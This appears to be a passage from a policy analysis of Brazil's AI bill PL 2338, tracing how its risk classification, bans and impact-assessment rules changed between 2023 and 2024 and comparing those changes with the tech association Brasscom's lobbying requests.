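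The bill requires public bodies, but not private employers, to stop using a system whose risks cannot be substantially reduced. Article 12's ban on discriminatory systems might still apply, and the authority can suspend a system as a penalty for breaking the law. But a private company's product would not automatically come off the market if an assessment found such a risk. Brasscom also did not say who would withdraw a system that failed its test of risks against benefits.

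The bill's procedure would also cost more, which matters to small software companies. Lemos and colleagues accept that such companies may have neither in-house experts nor money for consultants. They recommend adapting the assessment to the company's size and the technology's impact without removing its core. The bill similarly lets the authority set different conditions for small businesses and startups (article 32).

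### Self-assessment, standards and certification

An experiment described by Lemos and colleagues gives some support to Brasscom's belief that it is worthwhile for companies to assess their own systems. Open Loop, a programme supported by Facebook's AI division, had ten companies, most of them European, try out an impact assessment for automated decisions. By the end, all ten were better able to identify and reduce the risks of their products. The experiment does not show whether companies would also admit to a high risk if doing so brought them legal duties.

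One objection is that people inside a company may not notice what matters to those outside it. Lemos and colleagues advise assessors to consider risks from the point of view of the person the decision affects. They suggest involving civil society, academics and affected people where a system's reach or purpose justifies it, and recording the reasons if the company decides not to. A disabled applicant, for example, might point out that the ranking tool penalises gaps in employment, which its developers had considered a neutral criterion.

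Leaving the details to industry standards could also produce assessments that nobody can compare. Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) raised this problem about the later Senate text, which had dropped most of the 2023 method. Without a minimum method, suppliers acting in good faith may produce inconsistent assessments and even be penalized for choosing the wrong approach. Data Privacy Brasil wanted the law to restore the four stages of the 2023 bill and require public participation, which only the authority could simplify or waive. Its argument is partly about legal certainty, which Brasscom also wanted. A fixed minimum can make compliance easier if it is short.

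Azevedo and colleagues would go further and let the authority audit AI systems itself or order an independent external audit. Trade secrets would not block an audit, but the auditors would have to protect them. Accredited research institutions could access the audit data. Someone other than the seller could then test whether the ranking tool still ranked women lower.

Brasscom proposed optional certification to meet the need for outside checks. A third party would verify that a company had built the necessary measures into its processes, and issue a certificate for the company to show to authorities and customers. Brasscom argued that this would be quick, and that companies would seek certificates to stand out in the market. It wanted Brazil to accept certificates from any internationally recognised independent body, such as those recognised by the International Accreditation Forum.

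The certifiers would work from international standards. Brasscom pointed to two ISO/IEC projects, on AI risk management and the life cycle of AI systems, and to a voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute. It argued that standards can adapt to new technology faster than a law can. In June 2022, however, all three documents were still drafts, so Brazil would have depended on other bodies to finish them.

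A company can also be certified for good processes, such as documenting its data, training its staff and testing for bias, and still sell a ranking tool that disadvantages women. This matters because Brasscom wanted certification to bring considerable rewards. It suggested giving certified organisations more opportunities to use and share data, considering responsible practices in public procurement, and treating those practices as a mitigating factor when authorities impose penalties. If those rewards depended on paperwork alone, companies would have less reason to look for problems that the paperwork did not cover.

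The two sides are closer on certification than on the rest of the dispute. The bill already lets the authority set procedures for certifying high-risk systems (article 32), and Brasscom accepted that a law could make international standards binding by referring to them. Legislators could therefore let a system leave the high-risk class if its residual risk is low, but only with a certificate based on tests of the system itself and renewed after major changes. That would keep the incentive Brasscom wants for companies to invest in safeguards, while taking the final judgement away from them.

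## How the risk rules changed after 2023, and which changes match Brasscom's requests

### What Brasscom said once there was a bill

Brasscom's first known public statement on AI regulation after Pacheco filed the bill was Affonso Nina's speech to the CTIA on 25 October 2023. He had eight minutes. According to the Senado Federal transcript, he named no bill or article, and said only that the emphasis on risk was very strong in at least one of the bills before Congress. He probably meant PL 2338, since the other bills then before the committee consisted mostly of general principles.

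In his closing remarks, Nina called the concern with risk excessive and the risk exaggerated. He also opposed a central national agency for AI because, he said, technology changes so fast that legislators would be writing another law within a year and discussing an agency for quantum computing a year after that. He wanted companies to follow their sectors' rules and the data protection law, and accepted that Brazil needed a debate about ethical limits.

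Nina's evidence was about the benefits of AI. He mentioned AI that detects breast and lung cancer in Brazilian hospitals and tools that help small farmers price their produce. He also cited Brasscom's forecast that Brazil would invest more than R$660 billion in digital transformation between 2023 and 2026, about R$70 billion of it in AI. These figures show how much companies expected to spend, but not how often AI harms people, so they don't support the claim that the risk was exaggerated.

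In 2025 Brasscom again wrote at length about AI, this time in connection with a different law. The data protection authority, the ANPD, had asked for views on AI and the review of automated decisions. In its reply, Brasscom urged regulators to distinguish AI models, AI systems and complex systems, and gave a warehouse as an example. The model recognises goods in camera images. The AI system combines that model with tools that help plan deliveries. The complex system is the whole warehouse, including the equipment that packs the goods and prints the labels.

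Brasscom drew this distinction for data protection, but it also supports classifying AI by use. A model that counts boxes in one warehouse could monitor employees in another, and only the second use would worry most people.

The reply also divided responsibility for risk more clearly than the 2022 submission had. Developers would be responsible for how they build and train models and for reasonably foreseeable uses, while companies deploying a system would assess the risks of their own deployment. Brasscom called continuous monitoring crucial and recommended periodic audits, partly because unfair results may appear only after launch. This position is firmer than the AITDA, which had no timetable for monitoring. But Brasscom described these measures as good practice under the LGPD and did not ask Congress to put any of them into PL 2338.

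No Brasscom paper is known on the April, June, July or December 2024 text of the bill. Brasscom's June 2025 slides for the Chamber proposed no wording, and no later Brasscom statement on the Chamber's text is known. But Brasscom did contribute something before June 2024. In *Parecer*, the opinion that introduced his June substitute, Gomes (2024) thanked Brasscom by name, along with about thirty other bodies, including Coalizão Direitos na Rede and the banking federation Febraban. He did not say what any of them had proposed.

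### The preliminary assessment

The 2023 bill required every supplier to assess its system's risk before sale. The text the CTIA circulated in April 2024 still contained a preliminary assessment, and Fórum Empresarial complained about the burden in its letter of 3 May.

Article 12 of the June substitute extended the duty to both the developer and the deployer. They had to keep records of their assessments for five years, whatever the result. In exchange, sector regulators could simplify or waive the assessment. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) later asked the Chamber to restore something close to this.

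The committee met to hear the next version on 4 July 2024, but the vote planned for that month did not happen. Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado vota regulação da inteligência artificial nesta terça* attributed the delays to a deadlock over the report, involving business and the big technology companies.

By the end of 2024 the preliminary assessment had become voluntary, but the bill's text was inconsistent. Senator Mecias de Jesus pointed out in amendment 171 that article 12 made the assessment optional while article 25 still required developers of high-risk systems to share it with the authorities. He proposed deleting the requirement to share it.

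A voluntary assessment costs companies less, which Brasscom wanted. But making it voluntary goes further than Brasscom's own proposal, since the AITDA also began with a pre-assessment.

### The bans

The Senate moved away from Brasscom's position on banned systems. Article 13 of the June substitute kept the 2023 bill's three prohibitions and added bans on systems that facilitate the sexual abuse of children, systems that predict crime from people's personality or past behaviour, and autonomous weapons. Digital rights groups had asked for bans on predictive policing and autonomous weapons. Brasscom had proposed in 2022 that a particular system be banned only if its risks were found to outweigh its benefits, but none of the bans included this condition.

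The June text also changed the rule on live biometric identification in public spaces. The 2023 restriction applied to public security bodies, whereas the new ban applied to everyone, including private businesses such as shopping centres. However, the June text also added exceptions that would let police use the technology to recapture fugitives and carry out arrest warrants, and it removed the requirement for a specific federal law.

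The ban on crime prediction was poorly drafted. Article 14 of the same text allowed administrative authorities to use systems that predict offences by profiling individuals, because it listed them as high-risk rather than banned. A tool that estimates whether someone will reoffend could fall under both the ban and Article 14.

One change brought the bill closer to Brasscom's view that only a law can forbid a use of AI. The 2023 bill let the authority identify new cases of both excessive and high risk. Articles 15 and 16 of the June substitute gave regulators this power for high risk only, which would leave new bans to Congress.

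The version that the Senate approved in December still prohibited autonomous weapons and, with exceptions, live biometric identification in public.

### The high-risk list

The June list had thirteen uses instead of fourteen, and several of them were narrower. Health applications and critical infrastructure were now listed only where there was a "relevant risk" to people. The entry on biometrics now covered only emotion recognition. Gomes explained that biometric identification was already in mass use and that experience had shown it could not, as a rule, cause significant harm.

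Senator Carlos Viana, the committee's chair, had proposed taking credit scoring off the high-risk list. Gomes replied that it undeniably had serious consequences for people and must stay, yet article 14 of his substitute contains no entry for credit. Credit scoring might still come under the entry on access to essential private services, but a bank could dispute that.

Recruitment stayed on the list without any condition, so the applicant-ranking tool would remain high-risk. A program that only converts CVs into a common format might not be, because article 16 excluded intermediate technologies that do not influence the decision. The same article let a developer or deployer petition the authorities if it believed its system was not high-risk. Companies could therefore argue from the facts of their own case, as Brasscom had wanted, but the authorities would still decide.

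Gomes also dropped the 2023 bill's special liability rules and relied on the Civil Code and the consumer code instead, so a high-risk label alone would no longer make a company liable regardless of fault.

The power to extend the list caused more conflict. Viana proposed deleting it. Gomes refused because new applications appear too quickly for Congress to keep up. Brasscom had used the same point to argue against having a list at all. Industry did not have a single position. Pulitzer Center's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil’s AI Regulation* (2024) reports that the industry confederation CNI and technology companies wanted oversight limited to risks named in the law, while the government wanted regulators to be able to add more. A closed list would have given companies certainty, but Brasscom did not ask for one in 2022.

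Article 15 of the June text required regulators to consider the probability and severity of harm when they added a use to the high-risk list. At least one of twelve criteria also had to apply. One criterion was the extent and probability of a system's benefits, including the safeguards its makers had adopted. This resembles the AITDA, although benefits are an odd reason to classify a use as high-risk. Sector regulators could also declare that certain uses were not high-risk, whereas the 2023 article had mentioned only additions.

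Senado Federal's *Emenda aditiva ao art.14, do substitutivo ao Projeto de Lei nº 2338*, proposed by Senator Vanderlan Cardoso, would have added probability and severity to the opening words of article 14, so that they also applied to uses already on the list. A company could then have argued that its recruitment tool did not belong on the list because it was unlikely to cause serious harm. The amendment is closer to Brasscom's method than anything in the June text.

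The last changes before the vote concerned online platforms. The June substitute had added large-scale recommendation systems designed to keep people engaged. Gomes later accepted an amendment by Senator Marcos Rogério that removed them. According to Brasil de Fato, he also removed two provisions on information integrity at the opposition's request. One had made the risk to information integrity and the democratic process a criterion for classifying a system as high-risk.

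### The impact assessment

In June the algorithmic impact assessment still resembled the one in the 2023 bill. It had the same four stages, assessors still had to consider speculative evidence where harm could be irreversible, and companies still had to report unexpected risks immediately (articles 25 to 28). But the assessors no longer needed "functional independence", and companies had to involve affected groups only "whenever possible", depending on the risk and the company's size.

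The text the Senate approved omitted most of this method, as Data Privacy Brasil complained to the Chamber. Article 25, as Jesus reproduced it in his amendment, requires the assessment to cover at least the risks and benefits for fundamental rights, the measures that reduce the risks, and how effective those measures are. It leaves the rest to regulations.

This is much closer to the AITDA. But Brasscom wanted companies to work out the details, whereas under article 25 the state could write a method as demanding as the one the Senate had removed.

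### Brasscom's requests compared with the 2024 texts

The table compares the main requests in Brasscom's 2022 submission with the bill. Entries based only on the June substitute include the date.

| Brasscom's request | What the bill provided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cover only high-risk systems | Other systems remain covered, with few duties; in June, only people affected by high-risk systems or significant legal effects could demand an explanation (art. 6) | Partly met |
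| Exclude uses such as fraud detection and network security | No general exclusion; cybersecurity systems need not notify people (June, art. 5) | Not met |
| A simple pre-assessment | Compulsory in June, voluntary in December (art. 12) | Met, and exceeded |
| No fixed list of high-risk uses | A list that regulators can extend (June, arts. 14–16) | Not met |
| Consider severity and probability | Required when regulators add a use (June, art. 15) | Partly met |
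| Let low residual risk take a system out of the high-risk class | Companies may petition; safeguards count when regulators revise the list (June, arts. 15–16) | Partly met |
| Ban a use only if its benefits do not offset its risks | Outright bans (art. 13) | Not met |
| An impact assessment with general components only | Four stages in June, a short minimum in December (art. 25) | Partly met |
| Sector regulators instead of a central one | Sector regulators decide technical matters, but a central authority coordinates them (June, arts. 4 and 16) | Partly met |

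The changes matched Brasscom's requests on procedure more closely than its requests about who has the final say. By December the bill gave companies a lighter assessment and a shorter minimum method, but Congress still decided what to ban and which uses to list as high-risk.

### Whether industry pressure explains the changes

Critics of the bill's final form most often cite the removal of recommendation systems from the high-risk list. Reporters Without Borders, quoted by Pulitzer Center, blamed the removal on technology companies and far-right parties. It was a concession, but it undid a later addition, since the 2023 bill did not mention recommendation systems. The removal also matched no known Brasscom request, and in 2022 Brasscom had itself grouped recommendation with hiring and face recognition. Some Brasscom members run platforms and stood to gain from the removal, which is a reason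 to look for evidence that Brasscom lobbied for it but doesn't show that it did.

Brasil de Fato blamed an earlier failed committee vote on lobbying by technology companies and CNI, and on resistance from the right. Congresso em Foco reported that Gomes changed points that raised costs for business and directed the governance duties at high-risk systems. However, Pulitzer Center reported that he rejected other proposals from CNI and the private sector. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) called industry's manoeuvres extremely worrying and regretted the loss of protections for workers, but supported the text of 28 November as an attempt at balance.

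Pulitzer Center does not name Brasscom, and Brasscom is also missing from the main joint statements by business. It did not sign the May 2024 letter. Nor is it a listed member of the Coalizão pela Inovação e Responsabilidade em Inteligência Artificial, whose open letter *A regulação da inteligência artificial no Brasil deve levar em conta* (2023) objected to the bill's rapid progress. The coalition's members included the software association ABES. Statements by ABES or CNI therefore show what other parts of industry wanted, though Brasscom may have agreed with some of them.

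Other organisations also shared many of these ideas. At the hearing where Nina asked senators to regulate applications, Ana Amelia Menna Barreto of the Brazilian lawyers' institute, the IAB, said that the law should regulate the use of technology and not the technology itself. IAB's *Parecer*, its opinion on the July text, warned against legislating on what nobody yet understands and blocking innovation with too many rules. Brasscom had said much the same in 2022. A senator who softened the bill for this reason could have taken the idea from either organisation or from neither.

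Brasscom's 2025 reply to the ANPD and article 12 of the June substitute both divided responsibility between developers and deployers, but the substitute came first, so the reply could not have influenced it. Brasscom's 2022 submission came early enough to influence the bill, but the bill Pacheco filed a year later still contained a fixed list and a detailed impact assessment. The changes that suited Brasscom came in 2024, after many others had asked for them.

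Brazil has few of the records that might settle the matter. Senate sources told Núcleo, the Brazilian news outlet that produced the article on the Pulitzer Center's site, that it was "common knowledge" that technology companies drafted amendments for senators. When Núcleo asked who had attended the committee's final meetings, the Senate refused to release visitors' names, citing the data protection law.

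Aos Fatos' *How Big Tech Lobbying Shaped Brazilian Lawmakers’ Positions on AI Rules* used entry records released by the Chamber to count at least 83 visits by lobbyists for six companies, including IBM, Microsoft and Amazon, between May and October 2025. IBM had also asked at a public hearing for a looser risk classification than the Senate's. The legislators who replied to Aos Fatos denied that the meetings had influenced them. IBM and Microsoft executives have been candidates for Brasscom's board, but a company lobbying in its own name does not speak for the association. Attributing a change to Brasscom would require more direct evidence, such as a dated proposal whose wording reappears in the next version of the bill, or an amendment that credits the association.
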